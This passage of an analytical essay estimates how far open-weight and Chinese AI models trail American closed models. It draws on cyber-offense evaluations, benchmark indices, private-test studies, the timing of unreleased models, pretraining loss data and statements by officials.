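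| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The headline range of four to seven months leaves out the last row, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 got further than V4 Pro despite being seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro's five-month lag on the narrow tasks may also be too short. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places the model between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of five to eight and a half months. A longer lag for V4 Pro wouldn't change the open-weight lag, which is based on GLM-5.2.

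AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Both 2026 models had a shorter lag on the narrow tasks, but neither clearly did on the range The Last Ones. The evidence that the lag has narrowed therefore comes from two models on one kind of test, though AISI considers the narrow tasks stronger evidence because it has many more of them than ranges.

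Like CAISI, AISI counts from the closed model's release. Epoch's method would give a shorter lag. By that method, GLM-5.2 would be between two and four months behind on the narrow tasks, depending on when a closed model first beat Opus 4.6. If the first to do so was GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, the lag would be under two months.

AISI's setup probably also understates the open models' capability slightly, as AISI points out, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, though tokens from open models are cheaper. At list prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. On tasks that a model solves only occasionally, comparing models at equal cost would shorten the measured lag.

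### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out too late for that study. In the joint July evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

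The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the best American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, full control of the targeted program, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

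Because CAISI's combined hacking score for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, it is very uncertain. The ranking of models can change a lot from one hacking benchmark to another, as CAISI's own results from early July show:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

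Mythos Preview is 16 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but five points behind it on the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond. Kimi K3 could therefore be considerably better or worse at hacking in general than its ExploitBench score implies.

The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models doesn't imply a long lag. Kimi K3 scored only about nine points below GPT-5.5, which was three months old at the time. Much of the 44-point gap had opened since the spring, when closed models suddenly got much better at building exploits.

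Tests by the security firm Irregular allow a rough estimate of Kimi K3's lag. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model had solved any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios by the end of 2025. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one. If "early 2026" means January to March, Kimi K3 was four to seven months behind when its weights were released. This matches AISI's range, though solving a single scenario is a low bar.

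### Epoch's cyber index

On 16 October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. They used the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's index that measures hacking ability.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 hacking benchmarks to the general index, which contains almost none, and refits the whole index. It then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates each model's capability from its hacking results alone. Epoch scales the result to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether hacking skill is growing faster than general ability.

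Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), matches today's best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from October. AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares release dates instead. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 49 days by October, so its lag at release was about four and a half to five and a half months, within AISI's range. Epoch's longer estimate therefore doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind since June.

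If we count back from August instead, GLM-5.3 would be level with the closed models of late January and February, such as Opus 4.6. That can't be right, because GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6 in AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's hacking tests, and GLM-5.3 is much stronger. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is more than twice GLM-5.2's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

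The ExploitBench scores suggest an explanation for the estimate of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored 54%, between GPT-5.5 (41%) and Mythos Preview (57%), although Zhipu and CAISI may have run the test differently. If the three models rank in the same order on Epoch's index, and if Epoch counts Mythos Preview as part of the frontier, the frontier was last at or below GLM-5.3's level on 6 April. That was 6.3 months before Lee and Barry published their estimate and 4.7 months before Zhipu released the model's weights.

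AISI's and Epoch's figures therefore differ because of their methods, and the difference is not evidence that the lag changed between June and October. Epoch's estimate also does not independently confirm AISI's, because Epoch's index uses some of the same tests. In June, the index's roughly fifteen sources included AISI's own graded tasks and two of AISI's cyber ranges, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

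On ExploitBench, Zhipu had nearly repeated the spring's jump in closed models' hacking skill by August, although there had been good reason to expect the lag to grow. Epoch estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. At the old pace, closed models would not have reached that level until November 2026, and an open-weight developer five months behind would have reached it in about April 2027. AISI had warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

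GLM-5.3 did less well in longer attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading models.

### Is the cyber lag longer, and does distillation explain it?

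Epoch's estimate that open models are six to seven months behind at hacking is for a single day in October. On that day, by Epoch's September scores, Kimi K3 was 5.8 months behind on the general index under the lenient rule and 7.4 under the strict one. The general lag was therefore about as long as the hacking lag, unless GLM-5.3 had a higher general score than Kimi K3. Epoch's published figure of four months for general ability is not directly comparable with the hacking estimate, because it is an average for early 2026 under the lenient rule.

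CAISI's results, however, put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. The model performed similarly to GPT-5.2 overall and to the newer Opus 4.6 in hacking.

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that the lag is longer in cyber capability than in general capability, since it did much better on general benchmarks than on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the difference. American officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on them could come close to Claude on ordinary benchmarks without matching its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the American models with those filters switched off, so they measured skills that someone copying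 the public versions could hardly have reached.

The argument is plausible, and GLM-5.3's results may offer some support for it. By Zhipu's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of detecting software flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a timed test it completed 130 exploit-building tasks to Mythos 5's 247. This pattern fits the argument because defenders search for flaws all the time, so closed models probably answer more requests of that kind. However, Epoch suspects that the best models have already reached CyberGym's practical ceiling. If so, the similar scores don't show that the two models are equally good at finding flaws, and the contrast with their exploit results is weaker evidence for the argument.

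GLM-5.3's progress is harder to reconcile with the argument. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage of training on particular kinds of work. According to Zhipu's model card, its hacking ability grew faster than the developers expected. Post-training can include distillation, but if closed models refuse to write exploits, most of the new skill must have come from elsewhere. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, so refusals by American models would at most delay a Chinese developer briefly.

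Other suspected cases of distillation don't show the predicted weakness either. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but they also found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Closed models may not refuse such defensive work, so the result is compatible with The Decoder's explanation. GLM-5.1 is a clearer counterexample. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that it outperformed Opus 4.6, its alleged source, on a private test of ten scenarios that involved finding and exploiting real flaws. Copying alone can't make a model better than its source, though ten scenarios are a small sample.

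A more convincing explanation is that open models struggle with long tasks. Irregular found Kimi K3 competent in the basics of hacking but less reliable than the best closed models at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks. This would also explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks but nearly seven on The Last Ones, whereas refusals should have lowered its scores on both. AISI could not tell whether models got stuck on The Last Ones because they lacked hacking skill or planned badly. Clark suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones, which would put them further behind on any long, unfamiliar task, not just hacking.

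## Private tests and unreleased models

If open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones, as Clark suspects, they should be further behind on tests whose questions their developers have never seen. The most direct evidence comes from a forum study, *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), which found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones, so public benchmarks understate the lag "almost by a factor of two". Håvard Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, announced his team's study on about 28 May, just before Epoch published its four-month average.

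Lags can also come out too short because they compare only released models, and American labs use their models internally before they sell them.

### Seventeen benchmarks

Ihle's team took most of its data from Epoch's collection of benchmark results. It also checked who had run each test, which turns out to matter for the result:

| Who produced the scores | Private benchmarks | Public benchmarks |
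|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, with the same setup for every model | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
| Mostly one tester, with some reservation | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Largely the developers themselves, or outside submissions | none | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench |

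For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such measurements, each dated to the open model's release.

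This differs slightly from measuring one model's lag. Suppose the best open model scores 105 and its successor, released on 1 September, scores 112. Closed models had moved from 100 to 110 on 1 April and to 120 on 1 July. With a threshold at every point, the successor is 153 days behind closed models at 106 to 110 and 62 days behind at 111 and 112. Ihle's team would record each number once. The first is the lag just before the release and the second is roughly the lag just after it, so the method covers both the top and the bottom of the sawtooth. Its results are therefore closer to Epoch's averages over days than to Raschka's lags at release. The four to six months for public benchmarks agree well with Epoch's averages for early 2026, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the longer lag on private tests.

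The lag on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models barely changes the results after July 2024.

### Why private tests give a longer lag

Ihle's team suspects that developers of open models fail to filter some benchmark questions out of their training data, or train towards the tests, or both. The newsletter Interconnects argues more mildly that Chinese labs probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they have an incentive to look as if they are always just behind the best closed models. It adds that overfitting alone cannot explain how good the Chinese models are.

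Open models might also be weaker at the particular skills that private tests measure. To check, the team sorted the benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning. But all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't show whether the lag is longer because of the subject or because the tests are private.

WeirdML suggests that the skills being tested do matter. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, has not focused on this kind of work. When frontier scores rise slowly, the same gap in scores equals more months of lag. An open model could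 therefore have a long lag on WeirdML even if nobody had trained on leaked questions from any other test.

The open models may also have scored lower because they were not running properly. People with a private benchmark don't want to send their questions to the developer of the model they are testing, so they can run open models through an outside hosting company that promises to keep no data. Ihle's team, METR and Epoch all do this, and Epoch's May data include versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 that ran at the hosting company Fireworks. Such companies sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which makes it do slightly worse than it should. On a benchmark where closed models gain three points a month, a fault that lowered an open model's score by six points would add two months to the estimated lag.

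Comparing several hosts catches many of these faults, but Ihle's team warns that subtle ones are hard to detect. The team didn't estimate how much of the difference between private and public tests the faults explain. To find out, someone would have to run the same public benchmark on an open model both through its developer's own service and through the hosts that private testers use.

The source of the scores may also help explain the shorter lag on public benchmarks. In the table above, four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on scores from developers or outside submissions, and none of the private ones do. On Humanity's Last Exam, every threshold that an open model was first to cross rests on a self-reported score. Inflated self-reported scores would shorten the measured public lag even if the questions had never leaked. A fairer comparison would use only the six benchmarks in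 the first row, three private and three public, but the study gives no separate figure for them.

The private tests are also less private for some labs than for others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. When someone tests a closed model on ARC-AGI's "semi-private" questions, the questions pass through the lab's own service, while open models are tested through outside hosts. Any leak would raise the closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag.

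Private testers also cover fewer open models. A reader commented under the post that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, and that the newest Chinese model with an official ARC-AGI-2 score was Kimi K2.5, from January. CAISI had since measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46% on that test, but Ihle's team left the result out because CAISI used a different setup. An official score at that level would have added two lags for V4 Pro, one of about five months behind the closed models of November 2025 and one of eight or nine months behind an older closed model. Ihle's team agreed that scores like this could change its result.

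Nearly all of these problems raise the lag measured on private tests or lower the lag measured on public ones, so the real effect of keeping tests private is probably smaller than a factor of two. But the effect is unlikely to be zero. CAISI also found a large deficit on its private programming test, and it ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so a hosting company could not have caused the deficit.

Ihle's team thinks the lag on real work is probably even longer, because closed labs have more business customers and learn from what those customers do, though the team calls this speculation.

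### Furniture and mathematics

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about seven months behind the frontier on a test that few developers can have prepared for. The test measures visual and spatial reasoning using 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

That is 5.2 points a month. If the rise was steady, seven months would amount to 36 points, which would put the best open model somewhere in the forties. If each of the 60 photographs counts as one question, luck alone typically moves a score near 50% by about six points, or a little over a month's progress at that pace. The seven-month estimate is therefore fairly reliable for this one skill, but the skill is narrow and many users of language models never need it.

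The estimated lag in mathematics is similar. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI wrote with mathematicians and mostly keeps secret. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay written just after Kimi K3's launch, Epoch's first results put Kimi K3 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, so the lag on this test was at least 217 days. OpenAI's access to the problems makes the comparison with its model less reliable.

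### Kimi K3 on Moonshot's tests and on other people's

Moonshot's own results gave a much more flattering picture. When it launched Kimi K3, it published scores on 35 benchmarks, and the essay counts how often Kimi K3 came out ahead:

| Closed model | Age at Kimi K3's launch | Benchmarks on which Kimi K3 was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 |
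| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 |

On the 12 tests where Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, it was probably no more than 37 days behind the frontier, and perhaps not behind at all. But a count of wins doesn't show how large they were, and it depends on which tests are included. Moonshot chose 12 benchmarks for vision, 12 for work with tools, eight for coding and three for knowledge and reasoning. The list has nothing on hacking, biology, chemistry or very long texts, and little serious mathematics. If Moonshot had added ten tests of the kind on which Kimi K3 does badly, the model would have been ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of 45 tests instead of 12 of 35.

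All of this could be true even if every number Moonshot reported was accurate. Independent testers confirmed several of Kimi K3's strengths, including web design and, according to the essay, writing fast code for AI chips, where it matched Fable 5. They also found weaknesses, notably in building exploits, that Moonshot's selection of tests could not reveal.

The essay computes Kimi K3's lag at launch on two indexes. Together with FrontierMath, this gives a range for one model in one week:

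| Test | How the months are counted | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | between the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | between trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch's index, preliminary score | between the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch's index, preliminary score | between trend lines | 6.1 months |
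| FrontierMath | from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro | at least 7.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to tool use and short coding problems, which are also prominent in Moonshot's selection. Such tasks are easy to mark automatically, so developers can train models on them at scale. Kimi K3's lag is larger on tests less like these tasks, which fits both training towards the tests and a narrower range of skills. Hosting faults explain the pattern much less well. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when Epoch ran its first tests, so outside companies could not have been hosting the model.

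### Models that the labs keep to themselves

All these estimates compare models that customers can use, but in late 2026 there is plenty of evidence that the American labs have better unreleased ones. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's data published on 22 November also included an internal model, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model.

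It is tempting to add the lead of these models to the lag, but a secret model far above the follower's level affects only the score gap. The lag does change if the closed model that *matched* the follower existed for some time before its release. If both sides hold their models back, then:

*lag between internal models = lag between launches + American holding time − Chinese holding time*

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a long American holding time. Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, according to the essay. The public got a comparable model 105 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has about the same estimated score on Epoch's index (160, against 161 for Mythos Preview). However, the version that employees used in February may not have been the final one.

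By launch dates, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The essay, written in mid-July, presumed that Fable 5.1 had already finished training. If that was right, Anthropic had the model for at least 46 days before its release on 1 September. The table combines both holding times with some assumptions about Moonshot:

| Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for | Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro for | Lag between internal models |
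|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 days | 52 days |
| 46 days | 0 days | 98 days |
| 105 days | 0 days | 157 days |
| 105 days | 46 days | 111 days |
| 46 days | 46 days | 52 days |

An unreleased lead of three and a half months would triple the lag if Moonshot released its model the day it was finished. But Moonshot also has to test its models and prepare to serve them, and its engineers may well have had something better than Kimi K3 for much of the autumn. If both companies hold their models equally long before release, the delays cancel out. The essay's guess is that American labs' more thorough safety tests add about a month, which would make the lag in this example 82 days.

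Epoch AI warned in May that unreleased closed models make its average lag too low. That is true only to the extent that American labs hold their models longer than Chinese labs do. They probably do, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months on safety grounds. Chinese labs' holding times are much harder to determine. In one of the few cases on record, Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for a safety evaluation, but customers could already use the model by then.

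Unreleased models could distort the public lag more seriously if the labs never release them. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI never sold anything better than Claude Fable 5.2 while they kept improving their models internally. As soon as a Chinese model matched Fable 5.2, the lag between public models would be zero, however far ahead the internal ones were. The essay suggests that something like this may have happened in July, and that part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up may have come from American labs holding back their best models because the legal situation was uncertain.

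### A faster frontier

A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving, because a faster pace covers the same score gap in less time. Epoch's average gap of 8 points equals about seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, but Anthropic's models have improved faster than the frontier as a whole. The essay puts their pace at 18 points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included, which would make the 8-point gap equal to 5.3 or 3.8 months.

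This conversion can mislead just after the frontier speeds up, because the follower is still at a level that the frontier passed at the old speed. Suppose a frontier that gains 14 points a year suddenly starts to gain 28, while a follower seven months behind keeps gaining 14:

| Months since the speed-up | Score gap | Actual lag | Gap converted at the old pace | Gap converted at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
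| 0 | 8.2 points | 7 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 | 12.8 points | 7 months | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| 7 | 16.3 points | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 12 | 22.2 points | 9.5 months | 19 months | 9.5 months |

For seven months, the score gap grows while the lag stays the same. The follower then reaches the scores that the frontier passed at its new speed, and the lag starts to grow by half a month every month. If the follower doubles its speed at that moment, perhaps because it has worked out how the leaders did it, the lag stays at seven months, but the score gap remains twice its original size. A lag measured in late 2026 would therefore barely reflect a speed-up from the summer.

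Whether the frontier has sped up again is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, but was unsure of the cause. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a forum user reads a trend of 29 points a year from METR's graph and uses it to convert a difference of 1.6 to 1.7 points into three weeks. At 14 points a year, the same difference would be about six weeks.

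But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this is not a second acceleration of the frontier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same a year later, and Anthropic then caught up. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it was in 2023. If that is right, the sensible rate for converting today's score gaps into months is between 14 points a year and Anthropic's own pace.

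### OpenAI's pretraining data

The most dramatic evidence of a speed-up comes from pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that developers could use the measure in shared safety standards. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.) The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase.

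Two days later METR fitted two straight lines to the loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on it. A difference in loss of 0.05 between two models equals 27 months of progress at the old pace but less than four months at the new one.

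However, the lag of Chinese models should not be divided by seven, because the data don't measure that lag. They include no Chinese models, and no open-weight models except any that OpenAI itself may have trained. Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply that adds Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss therefore misses most of the difference that users noticed between those two models.

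Epoch's and METR's combined benchmark indices also show no break from trend like the one in the loss. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis.

The break may also be peculiar to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI making up for lost time and should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited in Don't Worry About the Vase, worries instead that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

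Even if the chart included a Chinese model, its lag would be hard to measure. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, while Epoch's index rose by 28 points. A Chinese model released today with GPT-5.2's loss would be a year behind if matched to GPT-5.2, but well over three years behind if a small measurement error put it level with GPT-4. On the steep part of the curve, the same error would shift the lag by only a few weeks or months. The data still give a reason to watch the lag in 2027. If OpenAI's faster pretraining makes its models more capable and Chinese developers can't match it, the score gap should widen first and the lag some months later.

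## Statements by officials, executives and analysts

Officials and executives usually give the lag as a range in round numbers, without publishing a calculation. Some know things that outside testers can't measure, such as their own company's unreleased models. Nearly all of them also want something from the government or investors.

### Three to six months in 2025

Soon after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put the American lead at three to six months. His reason, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, was that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. This is Raschka's method applied to a single pair of models, and Raschka's figure for R1 is almost the same, at 130 days (4.3 months).

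Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, gave the same range on 8 May. Its *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) bases the range on public benchmarks, Elo scores and industry experts' opinions, and adds that the lag was shrinking. The company also advised Western AI developers to protect themselves against distillation and theft, a field close to its own business.

Sacks repeated his estimate of three to six months on 10 June at an Amazon cloud-computing event in Washington, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. This time he used it to warn that too much regulation would damage American innovation. The White House later clarified that Sacks meant AI models and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

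Epoch's US–China study covers the same period and found no lag shorter than four months. An estimate of four to six months was therefore defensible for spring 2025, and three months was probably too low.

On 30 September, the Commerce Department published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed it up as "DeepSeek lags far behind" and thanked President Trump for the AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. In June, Sacks had called the same contest "a very close race". The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because CAISI had reported score gaps but no lag in months. But each man chose the description that supported his argument, since Sacks was opposing new rules and Lutnick was crediting the administration's policy.

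### The Beijing summit of January 2026

Some of the most pessimistic statements about Chinese AI came from its own developers. At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the estimate to several speakers, but Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes only Lin.

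Lin's figure is often cited next to estimates of the lag, but it doesn't imply any particular number of months, since a developer could stay three months behind forever or overtake the leaders from a year behind. Lin argued that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and could spend it on research for the next generation, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

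Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at the same meeting that the gap "may be widening". According to eWeek, Tang's reason was that American companies have many unreleased models, so benchmarks miss part of their lead. But the effect on the lag depends on how long each side holds its models back, and Tang could know this only for the Chinese side.

Public scores also gave Tang some support. On 31 December, about two weeks earlier, the Chinese lag in Epoch's US–China study was 260 days by the one-point rule and still growing. Tang's warning deserves more weight because it went against the interests of Tang's own company, Zhipu, which went public that month and raised 560 million dollars. Lin had a little less to lose by complaining about computing power, since an engineer asking for a bigger budget would say the same.

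Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. Yao thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could well be Chinese, since Chinese firms had quickly copied and then improved on Western technology in fields such as electric cars. But China, in Yao's view, lacked people willing to take risks on entirely new approaches.

### Six to nine months, until 16 July

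By the summer of 2026, the usual estimate in Washington of the US lead had risen from the three to six months of a year earlier. On 8 June, Sacks told a television interviewer that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sacks concluded from both estimates that strict regulation could lose the United States the race.

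Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at Anthropic, gave the same range at the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Chhabra called six to nine months "kind of an average if you look at models" and added that the lead could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. The midpoints of these ranges would mean that distillation halved the lead, but Chhabra offered no calculation for this. Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls at the time and said that it was closing millions of accounts a week that helped with distillation.

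Sacks and Anthropic agreed that the lead was six to nine months but drew different policy conclusions from it. Five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks considered the lead too short to allow for such delays, while Anthropic thought export controls could protect and extend it. Agreement between opponents makes the figure more believable, though both may have had CAISI's estimate of eight months in mind.

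The figure was also consistent with Epoch's index, which put the best Chinese model 7.9 months behind the frontier on 15 July under the strict rule. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 the next day cut the lag to 4.4 months.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Axios said that America's commanding lead was gone and that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago". These claims differ, because a model that matches the frontier of a few weeks ago is still a few weeks behind. The article's evidence came from Arena, which runs the blind ranking of front-end code that Kimi K3 had topped. In Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until Claude Fable 5 replaced it on 9 June. If no model released before then ranked above Kimi K3, its lag in the text ranking was about five weeks. Its lag on Epoch's index was more than three times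 as long.

On 18 July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Fedasiuk wrote that the conventional estimate of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index supports this, with a lag of five to seven weeks behind the nearest American models, but Epoch's index puts Kimi K3 about 19 weeks behind on the day of the report.

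The upper end of Axios's earlier range, 12 months, was already too long before Kimi K3. CAISI put the lag at eight months in May, and the private benchmarks in Ihle's study gave eight to ten. Starting from 12 months made the lag seem to shrink faster than it did. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) went further, saying China had gone from up to five years behind to a few months "in what seems like the blink of an eye", although the longest lag in Epoch's data since 2023 is 14 months.

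People used Kimi K3 to support views they already held. Sacks had by then given up the "AI czar" title but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He called the model "concerning" and blamed bans on data centres and the push for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars if China could get so close for much less, according to Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026). The lag can't settle these arguments, because it doesn't show why Chinese developers caught up or what American ones should have done differently.

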